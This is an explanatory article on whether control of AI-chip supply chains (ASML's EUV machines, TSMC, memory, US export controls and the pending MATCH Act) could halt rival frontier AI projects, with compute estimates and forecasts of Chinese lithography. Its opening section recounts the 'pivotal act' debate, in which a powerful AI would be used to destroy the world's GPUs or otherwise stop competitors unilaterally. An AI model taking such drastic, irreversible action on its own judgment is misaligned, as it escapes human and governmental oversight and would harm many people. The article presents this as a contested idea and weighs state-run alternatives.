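# Using semiconductor chokepoints to halt rival frontier AI projects

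## Why AI chips are proposed as a way to stop rival AI projects

The most capable AI models are trained in data centers with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Only a few companies can make those chips, and only one makes the most advanced machines used to print them. A stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers is a chokepoint, because whoever controls the suppliers can cut other people off. The United States has used these chokepoints since October 2022 to hold back China's AI industry. Some people who worry that AI could cause a global catastrophe want to know whether the same chokepoints could be used to keep anyone from training such an AI. Their target is frontier AI projects, meaning efforts to train a model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time.

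### The argument for a pivotal act

Suppose a company works out how to build a very capable AI that is aligned, meaning it reliably does what its builders intend. The company's care won't protect anyone if a competitor builds an unaligned one a year later.

In September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who disagree about how hard alignment is, discussed this problem in a long written dialogue. Yudkowsky expected that once someone had artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) and could scale it to dangerously superhuman levels, there would be a period of three months to two years, at best, when only a very few actors had it. Those few might manage not to scale it that far, but after that too many people would have the code. One of the first actors would therefore have to use that period to carry out a "pivotal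 act", an action that keeps everyone else from destroying the world.

Yudkowsky argued that stopping rival AI projects would take an AI. He reasoned that if people could do it unaided, they could do it today, and that as far as he could tell, no such act exists. Chip policy is, in effect, a candidate for an act that people could carry out without an AI.

His standing example was to have the AI build self-replicating nanomachines that spread through the open air and melt all the world's GPUs (graphics processing units), the kind of chip that most AI developers train on. He used "melt all GPUs" to indicate roughly how powerful the AI would have to be and roughly how outrageous the act would be. He did not offer it as a plan, because nanomachines in the open world would run into far too many complicated details, all of which the AI would have to handle correctly. He had an easier act in mind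 but declined to name it because it, too, was far outside what was politically acceptable.

Destroying every AI chip once would not halt rival AI projects, because factories would make more and the governments whose chips were destroyed would investigate who did it. A halt also requires preventing new clusters of chips from being built. It keeps a project from reaching a dangerous level for as long as the control lasts, while a delay only makes the project reach that level later. Voluntary restraint by the leading developers is a delay, because chips keep getting cheaper and researchers keep publishing better methods, so each year weaker groups can do what only the leaders could do before.

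The size of the pivotal act matters because a larger act requires a stronger AI, which is harder to align and gives its builders fewer chances to find their mistakes while those are still harmless. Ngo proposed a milder task, in which the AI would speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky replied that this was more dangerous, since the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and that he would rather have it think about nanomachines. Ngo then asked about an AI that only proves mathematical theorems. Yudkowsky answered that if some pivotal act needed no more than that, it would immediately become the obvious research priority.

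Anything that makes rival AI projects easier to stop therefore makes alignment easier. If governments could stop dangerous projects by policy, an aligned AI would not have to be strong enough to stop them itself, so even a fairly weak one could be useful. It could also arrive after decades of work on alignment, because no competitor would be about to build a dangerous AI first.

### Whether states could do the stopping

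Some people accept every premise of this argument, agreeing that AGI could kill everyone and that an unsafe project will probably succeed somewhere if the world lets all of them run, but deny that the first careful developer must therefore shut the others down itself. They argue that well before AGI, such a developer will have systems with abilities that influential outsiders had thought impossible. It can show these systems to those outsiders, who can then help write rules that states enforce with their ordinary powers.

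These critics also think that planning a pivotal act does damage even if the act never happens. A company that intends to disable its competitors' hardware has to hire people who are comfortable with that. Staff leave and talk, competitors learn that they are targets, and everyone works faster. Once the company has its powerful system, it will be strongly tempted to use it before someone else acts. The critics think a way to shut down hardware in an emergency may well be worth having, but that an AI company should not control it.

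People who doubt that a frightening demonstration of AI would lead the major governments to ban dangerous AI together usually point to gain-of-function research. This research alters pathogens, in some cases to make them spread more easily or do more harm, so that scientists can study the result. The world has not banned it, even though many people have drafted rules against it and many published experiments have frightened the public. The doubters admit that the comparison is imperfect, but they think the differences strengthen their case, because everyone knows what a plague looks like and no giant industry stands to profit from making one. Some of them conclude that one team with a powerful AI is many times more likely to stop dangerous AI than any coalition of governments, even after allowing for the hostility that the team's plans would provoke.

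Two answers have some force. First, a state may respond differently to an AI that could plausibly overthrow it than to a modified virus, because the AI threatens lawmakers themselves rather than people in general. However, COVID-19 put heavy strain on the US and Chinese governments and led to no ban on risky virus research. Second, a team that destroyed the world's chips would make an enemy of every government, including its own. It would then have to defend itself against armies, persuade governments, or replace them. An AI that could safely do any of these may be about as hard to align as one that could safely run the world, so acting unilaterally seems considerably harder than its supporters suppose.

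The gain-of-function comparison is decent evidence that alarming demonstrations do not produce bans, but it is weaker evidence about chips. Any competent biology laboratory can alter a virus, so a ban works only if nearly every government enforces it. Advanced chips come from a handful of companies in a handful of countries, so a few governments can withhold them from everyone else on their own. They have already started to, but mostly to stay ahead, and blocking a rival for that reason does not commit a government to halting its own AI projects.

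### Who makes the chips

The AI chip supply chain starts with lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. Chipmakers print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that can weigh 165 tons. Only ASML in the Netherlands builds these machines, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development.

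ASML sells to foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. One foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. It makes most of them in Taiwan, although it is investing heavily in plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. According to Epoch AI, TSMC also controls essentially all capacity for the advanced packaging step that joins the processor to its memory.

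An AI chip can process data much faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so designers surround the processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is now the most expensive component. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. In late 2025, HBM was perhaps the tightest limit on how many AI chips the world could produce. Epoch AI found that four American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of advanced packaging and HBM by value in 2025. A newcomer with an excellent design and plenty of money would still need suppliers willing to sell it packaging and memory.

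Most AI chip designers own no factories. Nvidia accounts for about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025, and for more than 66% of the AI computing power in use. Google is next with its own chips, called TPUs, and is growing fast. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. (The H100, released in 2022, is the customary yardstick. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips.) Huawei, which accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, is an important exception because it has its chips made through a separate supply chain, after US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

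The finished chips go into data centers. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute (the computing power that trains or runs models) at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, Epoch AI reports, and by November 2026 the largest was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of that capacity.

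Cloud providers, which rent out chips over a network, are at the end of the chain. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A cloud provider could therefore stop a frontier training run by closing an account. But Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied frontier developers together use probably less than half of the world's AI compute, which leaves a great deal of hardware that a new project with money could try to rent.

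AI compute is distributed just as unevenly among countries. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes for itself.

How quickly an intervention takes effect depends on where in the supply chain a government applies it. If ASML stops shipping machines, a foundry can keep making chips with the ones it has. If Nvidia stops shipping chips, its customers can keep training models in their existing data centers. Only cutting off cloud access has an immediate effect. Upstream restrictions are easier to enforce, however, because they involve fewer companies: only ASML makes EUV machines, while many companies resell servers.

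### Four properties that make compute governable

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips, and a government could in principle try to restrict any of these. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is by far the easiest to control because of four properties.

Large-scale compute is detectable because a frontier training run needs thousands of specialized chips in a large building that draws a great deal of electricity. It is excludable because a customs officer can stop a crate of chips and a data center can turn a customer away, whereas nobody can recall an algorithm or a trained model once it is on the internet. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one runs, while there is no comparable way to count insight. Its supply chain, described above,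 is concentrated and slow to expand. Data, algorithms and trained models lack most of these properties because they are easy to copy, and a person who gives one away still has the original.

Sastry and colleagues argue that a government could use these properties to see who is training what, steer compute toward some uses and away from others, and enforce rules against reckless projects. Their ideas for enforcement include physical limits on how many chips can be networked together, and hardware that needs several parties' consent to start a risky training run. They disagree among themselves about which of these ideas would be wise, and some still need basic research.

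They also acknowledge where the approach fails. Algorithms and hardware improve, so a given level of ability takes less compute each year. Some narrow models with dangerous abilities, for instance in military use, never needed much compute. Each restriction also gives the people it restricts a reason to smuggle, hide what they are doing, or build their own supply chain. This last response is a particular problem for a permanent halt, because a chokepoint lasts only as long as the alternatives are worse, and restricting access encourages people to fund those alternatives.

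### How many chips a training run needs

Quantifiability can be made concrete with one line of arithmetic. Engineers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, each of which is one FLOP:

total FLOP = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's top speed that it actually achieves. It is well below one because chips spend much of a run waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

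An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second. At an assumed 40% utilization, one chip running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6, or about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, which some governments have considered as a legal threshold, needs about 32,000 such chips to finish in 90 days.

A developer can trade these terms against one another, up to a point. Halving the number of bits in each calculation roughly doubles a chip's speed, so a team that can train in 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic needs only about 16,000 H100s. There is less room to make up for fewer chips with a longer run. With 1,000 chips the same run would take nearly eight years, and anyone who waited a few years and bought newer chips would finish sooner. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but that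 trend may end around 2027.

Thirty-two thousand chips are hard to hide and, for a large company, easy to buy. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity for computing power equivalent to some 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. At that ratio, 32,000 H100s would draw about 50 megawatts, roughly as much as 40,000 American homes. Yet at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The chips in the example come to under 2% of OpenAI's supply and about 5% of SpaceXAI's. (Much of that supply answers customers' questions or runs experiments, so the share available for one big run is smaller than the totals suggest.)

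A training run of 10^26 FLOP is no longer exceptional. Grok-3 was the first model above that size, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest run with a public estimate, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, equivalent to about 160,000 H100s running for 90 days. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold every 17 months. If that trend has held since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest runs of late 2026 are around 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

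A partial control would delay a rival without stopping it. If a government held a rival to a tenth of the leader's compute, and both kept growing at the same fivefold annual rate, the rival would reach any given size of training run about 17 months after the leader. It may well get there sooner, since it can also copy the leader's methods. Seventeen months is long compared with Yudkowsky's window of three months to two years, and might greatly help people who are trying to solve alignment in a hurry.

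### Installed chips and new ones

Most chip controls affect newly made and sold chips, but not those already installed. This gap matters less when the total installed is growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power chipmakers add each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If growth were steady at that rate, chips sold in the past year would account for about 60% of all the computing power ever sold, and chips sold in the past two years for about 84%.

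A buyer cut off from new chips therefore falls behind quickly. A country that had a tenth of the world's AI compute and could neither buy nor make more chips would have less than 2% after two years of growth elsewhere. If the aim is to keep one's own side ahead, such a cutoff would almost completely achieve it.

Cutting off new chips is less effective at preventing a catastrophe, because the country keeps every chip it already has. Melting the GPUs, though an absurd idea, would remove those chips too. AI hardware generally lasts for several years. For leading chips released since 2017, the median gap between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. A project with 32,000 H100s can finish a run of 10^26 FLOP every 90 days for as long as the machines keep working, and each improvement in algorithms lets the same run produce a more capable model. The danger depends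 on what the project can do with its own chips, not on its share of the world total.

Four questions separate a control that could take the place of a pivotal act from one that could not:

- Whom does it reach? An export control binds foreign buyers and leaves the companies at home free to carry on, and a dangerous system built at home is no safer.
- Does it touch chips already installed? If it does not, then whatever the existing stock can train, someone can still train.
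- How long does it hold? Smugglers find routes, rivals build their own factories, and governments change their minds. Epoch AI records that Washington tightened its chip rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 and partly loosened them later the same year.
- Does it stop dangerous training, or only delay it? A halt has to hold even as chips and algorithms improve, for as long as nobody knows how to build the thing safely.

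## The ban on selling EUV lithography machines to China

In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to keep ASML from selling EUV machines to China, and in 2019 the Dutch government blocked a sale. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. Of the chip controls now in force, this one applies furthest up the supply chain from the data center. It restricts the machines used to make AI chips, so it can take years to affect which models anyone can train.

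### How an EUV machine prints a chip

A chipmaker coats a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. A lithography machine shines light onto a mask, a plate carrying an enlarged pattern for one layer of the chip, and projects a smaller image of the pattern onto the photoresist. The chipmaker then dissolves the exposed photoresist, etches the pattern into the material underneath, and repeats the process for the next layer. An advanced chip has dozens of layers, and each must line up with the one below it to within a few nanometers (billionths of a meter).

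The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be:

narrowest line = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the photoresist and other details of the process, and it can't go below 0.25 with a single exposure. The best older machines, called immersion DUV, use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. The narrowest line they can print is about 36 nanometers. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, so a standard EUV machine can in principle print lines of about 10 nanometers, even with a numerical aperture of 0.33.

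EUV light is difficult to make. Lasers hit molten tin 50,000 times a second, producing a plasma at 200,000 degrees Celsius that gives off the light, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine keeps it in a vacuum and steers it with mirrors instead of the lenses used in older machines. The mirrors take months to make. Light reflects off the mask, which is also a mirror, and more mirrors shrink the image to a quarter of its size. The wafer moves under the beam until the machine has exposed every chip on it.

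ASML had a working prototype of an EUV machine in 2001, but chipmakers did not sell chips made with its EUV machines until 2019. ASML tried xenon as the source of the plasma before it settled on tin. Its Japanese competitors, Canon and Nikon, never developed a profitable EUV machine. ASML could afford more than a decade of losses on EUV partly because its future customers TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in it. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a detailed history.

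Each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on some 5,100 suppliers. ASML's contracts forbid its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. The mirrors come from a subsidiary of the German company Carl Zeiss that works only for ASML and is 24.9% owned by it. ASML bought Cymer, which makes the light source, in 2013. A competitor would therefore have to replace the suppliers as well as ASML.

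### Making advanced chips with older machines

An immersion DUV machine can print a 28-nanometer chip with one exposure per layer. (Such labels once measured a part of the chip but now only name manufacturing generations, with smaller numbers for newer ones.) To make anything much finer, the chipmaker has to expose the same layer repeatedly. It prints and etches every other line, then shifts the pattern and prints the lines in between. Chipmakers have used this technique, called multipatterning, to reach the 7-nanometer generation, and in theory it can reach 5 nanometers.

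The repeated exposures reduce the number of wafers each machine can process. ASML's current flagship immersion machines can expose 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). If a layer needs four exposures, that falls to about 80 wafers an hour for the layer, and every pass also needs its own etching and cleaning.

Extra patterning passes also lower the yield, which is the share of chips that work. Each new pattern lands slightly out of place relative to the last one, and these overlay errors accumulate. If each extra pass ruined 1% of the chips that still work, about 74% would be left after thirty extra passes. Yield falls more for AI chips than for phone chips because AI chips are larger, so the same density of defects ruins a larger share of them.

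Despite the ban on EUV machines, Chinese factories can make AI chips by using multipatterning on older immersion DUV machines, though at a higher cost and in smaller numbers. Governments that wanted to limit China's production further have therefore turned to restricting the DUV machines as well.

### Later limits on DUV machines and memory

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, restricted exports of AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. In 2023 the Netherlands limited exports of some DUV machines, and Japan, where Nikon and Canon are based, restricted exports of its own chipmaking equipment. BIS added more types of equipment to its list in October 2023.

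The United States has some authority over machines built in Europe through its foreign direct product rules, under which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims jurisdiction over certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended that claim to foreign chipmaking equipment that contains parts nobody could produce without American technology.

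The December 2024 rule also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. This may matter as much as the lithography limits, because a Chinese foundry that solved all its lithography problems would still need a Chinese company to make the memory.

BIS justifies all of these rules by citing China's military modernization and surveillance, and it designed them to leave global commercial supply chains largely unaffected. TSMC, Samsung and Intel can buy as many EUV machines as ASML will build for them. The ban therefore affects Chinese foundries and the AI developers who depend on them, while the companies that train the most capable models, nearly all of them American, still get their chips.

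The rules still allowed China to buy many machines. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project. The Dutch government still lets some Chinese factories buy one immersion model, the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7-nanometer chips with multipatterning. China accounted for 41% of ASML's machine sales in 2024 and 33% in 2025.

### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in the US House and Senate in April 2026 to close this gap. The bill would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China and treat every factory run by five Chinese companies as a restricted site, according to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office. The five are Huawei, the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

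As introduced, the bill would also stop ASML from servicing the machines those companies already have. This would add to the October 2022 rules, which already restrict the support Americans may give to the production of certain chips in China. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a servicing ban would gradually degrade existing factories, including those that make China's most advanced chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese chipmakers have prepared for a ban by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the gray market. The ban would not affect AI chips already in data centers.

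The Netherlands and Japan would get 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' machines. A House committee approved an amended version of the bill by 36 votes to 8 on April 22, according to BillTrack50. The committee relaxed a ban on certain etching tools but kept the immersion DUV ban intact, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

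The bill hadn't become law by early December 2026. Its supporters had attached it to the annual defense bill, which Congress hopes to pass before the end of the year. On December 5, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Chris McGuire, who studies China and technology at a New York think tank, said he expected it to pass by then. On December 8, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the proposal was too broad and expected it might slip to 2027.

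The Dutch government is trying to stop the bill. Its trade minister, Sjoerdsma, arranged to fly to Washington that week, and its foreign ministry had already called measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Dutch say they should decide for themselves what Dutch companies export. They also have a financial interest, since the bill could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales (IO+, 2026, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*).

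This dispute suggests that it would be hard to use ASML to halt AI. The Netherlands agreed to withhold EUV machines, but it resists withholding older types, which bring in much more of ASML's revenue from China. A halt would also require ASML to stop selling to Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, which account for most of its business. Even then, the hundreds of EUV machines that ASML has already shipped would keep printing chips until they wore out.

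### What Chinese factories make without EUV

SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes 7-nanometer chips in volume. TSMC began doing so in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometer chips. SMIC's most advanced process, N+3, is used to make Huawei's Kirin 9030 processor. SMIC has also been trying to make 5-nanometer chips but apparently has not yet reached a workable yield.

*Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that SMIC reached 7 nanometers with DUV machines that Chinese companies stockpiled before the restrictions took effect. ASML made the machines, and SMIC used no Chinese-made lithography equipment to reach 7 nanometers.

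Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025, though some of these contained processors that TSMC had made for a front company. Epoch AI's other figures allow a rough conversion into computing power. At the end of 2025, the five best-supplied frontier developers were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That was probably less than half of the world's total, which would put the total above 12 million. At recent growth rates, about 60% of that, or just over 7 million, was less than a year old. If Huawei's chips were about as fast as the average, it produced around 400,000 H100-equivalents that year. Nvidia, with two-thirds of the year's world total, produced nearly 5 million.

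The Huawei number could easily be off by a factor of two, so it could be anywhere from 200,000 to 800,000. Even at the high end, Nvidia is far ahead, and its chips are also individually better. The best Chinese chips are closer to what Nvidia released about five years ago than to what it sells now, according to *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* by CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia. Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia chips for training, partly because the software for them is more mature.

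The absolute number is more informative than the comparison with Nvidia for someone worried about dangerous training runs. If a developer could get the equivalent of 400,000 H100s to work together, it would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a week. A run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, around the likely size of the largest runs in late 2026, would take about a year. So the ban makes it very hard for a Chinese project that relies on Chinese chips to keep up with the frontier, but the project could still fairly easily do what frontier projects did a year or two earlier.

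Memory also holds China back. CEIAS finds that China cannot make processors or memory chips of the quality and in the volume it needs. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of DRAM chips, the ordinary working memory of a computer. CXMT is China's main DRAM producer, and American rules already restrict equipment for factories that make DRAM finer than 18 nanometers. YMTC, which makes the flash memory used for storage, has found a way around similar limits. According to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), American suppliers provided about half of YMTC's equipment before the 2022 restrictions, and the company is now moving toward factories built mostly with Chinese tools. Flash memory depends less on fine lithography than AI processors do, so YMTC's success may not carry over.

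### Chinese attempts to replace ASML

In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. Former ASML engineers, working under false names and with false identity cards, had reverse-engineered the company's machines and finished the prototype in early 2025. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made a working chip.

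The team took parts from old ASML machines and bought other parts secondhand, sometimes through chains of companies that hid the real buyer. About a hundred recent graduates took components apart and put them back together while cameras filmed each desk, and those who succeeded got bonuses. The biggest problem was the optics, because the team couldn't get mirrors like the ones Zeiss makes. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

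A second effort, to build immersion DUV machines, is further along. In July 2026 a little-known state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, began producing them, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Aishengna had absorbed engineers from China's two main lithography companies, SMEE and Yuliangsheng, and planned to make about five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. By the end of July it had delivered the first five, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

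ASML ships about 130 immersion machines a year and plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). That increase would be about 39 machines, nearly twice what Aishengna hopes to make in total. The Chinese machines also need testing, and SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are to receive the first ones for trials on their production lines rather than for volume production. The *Financial Times* compared an earlier Yuliangsheng machine, which SMIC started testing in 2025, with a model that ASML introduced in 2008.

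Analysts at JP Morgan pointed out that a handful of machines is far from high-volume manufacturing. A factory needs machines that stay accurate, fast and reliable over thousands of wafers, and Aishengna has published no figures for any of these qualities. Several critical parts still come from Japan. Late deliveries of these parts limited production in 2026, and a future export control could cut them off.

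The third announcement came in October 2026, when a startup called Langdao Silex showed a light source for EUV machines. It claims that 90% of the components are Chinese and that it can bring the source to market in three to five years. The source produces a little over 15 watts, as Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reported, while ASML's produce around 600. Power determines speed, because the photoresist needs a certain dose of light. With everything else equal, a machine with a 15-watt source would need about 40 times as long to expose each wafer. (A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts by a different method.)

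A light source is also only one part of a lithography machine. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspected that China publicizes prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that the restrictions are pointless (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Ahn recalled that China had announced a DUV machine years earlier, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

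### When China might catch up

Predictions about Chinese lithography differ less than they seem to, because they refer to different milestones. Some are about a prototype that makes light, others about a machine that a factory has agreed to test, and others about a fleet of machines that print millions of good chips. These milestones can be a decade or more apart. ASML took 18 years to get from its first working EUV prototype to commercial chips.

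| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | 2032–2038 | 2037–2044 | Large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips (DUV) or 5 nm chips (EUV) on Chinese machines |
| UBS, September 2026 | 2028–2031 | Unlikely before 2036 | High-volume production of immersion DUV machines; development of EUV machines |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | By 2030 | Pre-commercial by 2030 | Fully Chinese DUV machines; EUV machines not yet ready for commercial use |
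| People close to the Shenzhen project, December 2025 | – | 2030 | Working chips from the prototype |

The AI Futures Project estimated China's lithography timeline in two ways. The first started from China's best machine, Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype, which it judged to be about level with ASML's systems of 2007. Counting from 2007, ASML took 8 years to ship a machine capable of 7-nanometer chips, and TSMC took 11 years to sell such chips in volume. At the same pace, China would reach those milestones in 2033 and 2036. The second estimate used the 23 years between 1997, when an American-led consortium started commercial EUV development, and 2020, when TSMC used EUV for 5-nanometer production. If China's effort began in 2015, when a national plan first set EUV as a goal, the same interval ends in 2038. If the serious work began only in 2021, it ends in 2044.

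The AI Futures Project presents these as starting points taken from a single company's experience. China can skip dead ends like xenon, steal designs, hire people who have done the work before, and spend without needing to make a profit. AI may also speed up the research, though nobody knows how to estimate by how much. But ASML built on suppliers that were already the best in the world, and it tuned its machines in the factories of TSMC, Intel and Samsung. China's suppliers of optics and photoresist are much weaker, and its chipmakers have less experience.

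The news of Aishengna's production did little to discredit a forecast barely a month old, though ChinaTechNews.com presented it as an embarrassment. The forecast concerned large-scale production of 7-nanometer chips, and five machines on trial don't amount to that. The forecasters already knew of the Yuliangsheng prototype and of plans for mass production in 2027, so the July news put China perhaps a year ahead of the schedule they had assumed. UBS, which knew about the July shipments, still expected volume production of DUV machines to take another two to five years. A stronger reason to move the dates forward would be a Chinese factory selling chips made on Aishengna machines and publishing its yield.

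On present evidence, the EUV ban will probably remain effective into the second half of the 2030s, provided that the Dutch government keeps enforcing it. That is much longer than Yudkowsky's window of three months to two years, but his window starts when AGI arrives, whereas the ban has been in place since 2019.

### Whether the ban speeds up its own replacement

Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argued in October 2026 that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. He has an obvious interest in making this argument, but many people with no such interest agree with him. Defenders of the ban reply that China would have tried to build its own tools anyway.

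China was trying to build its own lithography machines before the first restriction on EUV, when Chinese companies could buy the best DUV machines in the world. The state set up SMEE in 2002 to build a DUV machine as part of a national technology program. That effort fell well short, so the government began another in 2008. SMEE built a prototype of a 90-nanometer machine in 2011 and has sold almost none of these machines since. In 2015 the "Made in China 2025" plan added EUV to the goals.

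Chinese chipmakers didn't want Chinese lithography machines, because ASML's were better and available to them. As late as 2023, a Chinese semiconductor executive told the *Financial Times* that no chipmaker had ever dared to run a domestic lithography machine in its factory. Without a factory to test them in, the toolmakers couldn't find out what was wrong with their machines.

Export controls changed that. Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020 and began supporting domestic toolmakers. One of them, SiCarrier, was founded in 2021, and its affiliate Yuliangsheng built the machine that SMIC is now testing. Chinese suppliers' share of all equipment bought by Chinese factories rose from about 10% to 35% in the three years to 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Since the end of 2025, the government has required factories to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic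 suppliers. It could have imposed such a quota without American controls, but chipmakers would have had much more reason to resist it.

So both claims are partly right. China would have kept spending on lithography in any case, and the controls supplied the toolmakers with customers. The pattern across types of equipment fits this. In etching and deposition, where American companies had been major suppliers and Washington restricted them directly, the Chinese share is over 40%. In lithography, where Chinese factories can still buy many of ASML's DUV machines, it is 18%, most of it in tools for older chips and packaging. (Lithography is also simply harder, which explains some of the gap.)

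The ban may still have made sense for anyone who wanted to slow China down. Had ASML been free to sell, SMIC could have started learning to use EUV machines around 2020. Even if the ban has brought a Chinese EUV machine forward by five years, it will arrive more than a decade after SMIC could have bought one from ASML. Two people with knowledge of the Shenzhen project and a third source told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips.

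The acceleration matters more to someone who wants to keep the option of a halt. If China still depended on ASML for machines, spare parts and engineers, other governments could use that dependence as leverage if they someday decided that a particular kind of AI training had to stop. Each restriction imposed before then to stay ahead of China reduces that leverage by giving Chinese companies more reason to do without ASML. The MATCH Act would reduce it more than the EUV ban did, because it would end China's access to the DUV machines that its factories still prefer and shift all of that demand to Aishengna. Once Chinese factories can print advanced chips in volume on Chinese machines, neither the Dutch nor the US government will be able to stop them, and a halt that covers China will need Beijing's consent.

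## The US ban on selling advanced AI chips to China

The lithography ban limits how many chips China will be able to make in the 2030s, but a Chinese company that wants to train a model this year cares more about which chips it can buy. US companies design most of the world's AI chips, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the best ones to China. These restrictions are the closest thing to a real test of whether withholding chips stops a rival. Chinese developers now have far less computing power than American ones and say this holds them back, but their best models are only months behind.

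### Which chips need a license

BIS released the first version of the rule on October 7, 2022. It sets performance limits and requires a license to send China any chip that exceeds them. BIS reviews most of these applications under a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses unless the applicant has an unusually good case.

The main limit uses a score called total processing performance (TPP):

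TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. In 8-bit arithmetic it performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long, which gives the same TPP. A chip designer therefore can't meet the limit by quoting the speed at a different precision.

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan and could ship them to Shenzhen without sending them through the United States. BIS can still restrict these shipments under a foreign direct product rule because TSMC uses American tools and software. BIS also applies a foreign direct product rule to foreign chipmaking machines.

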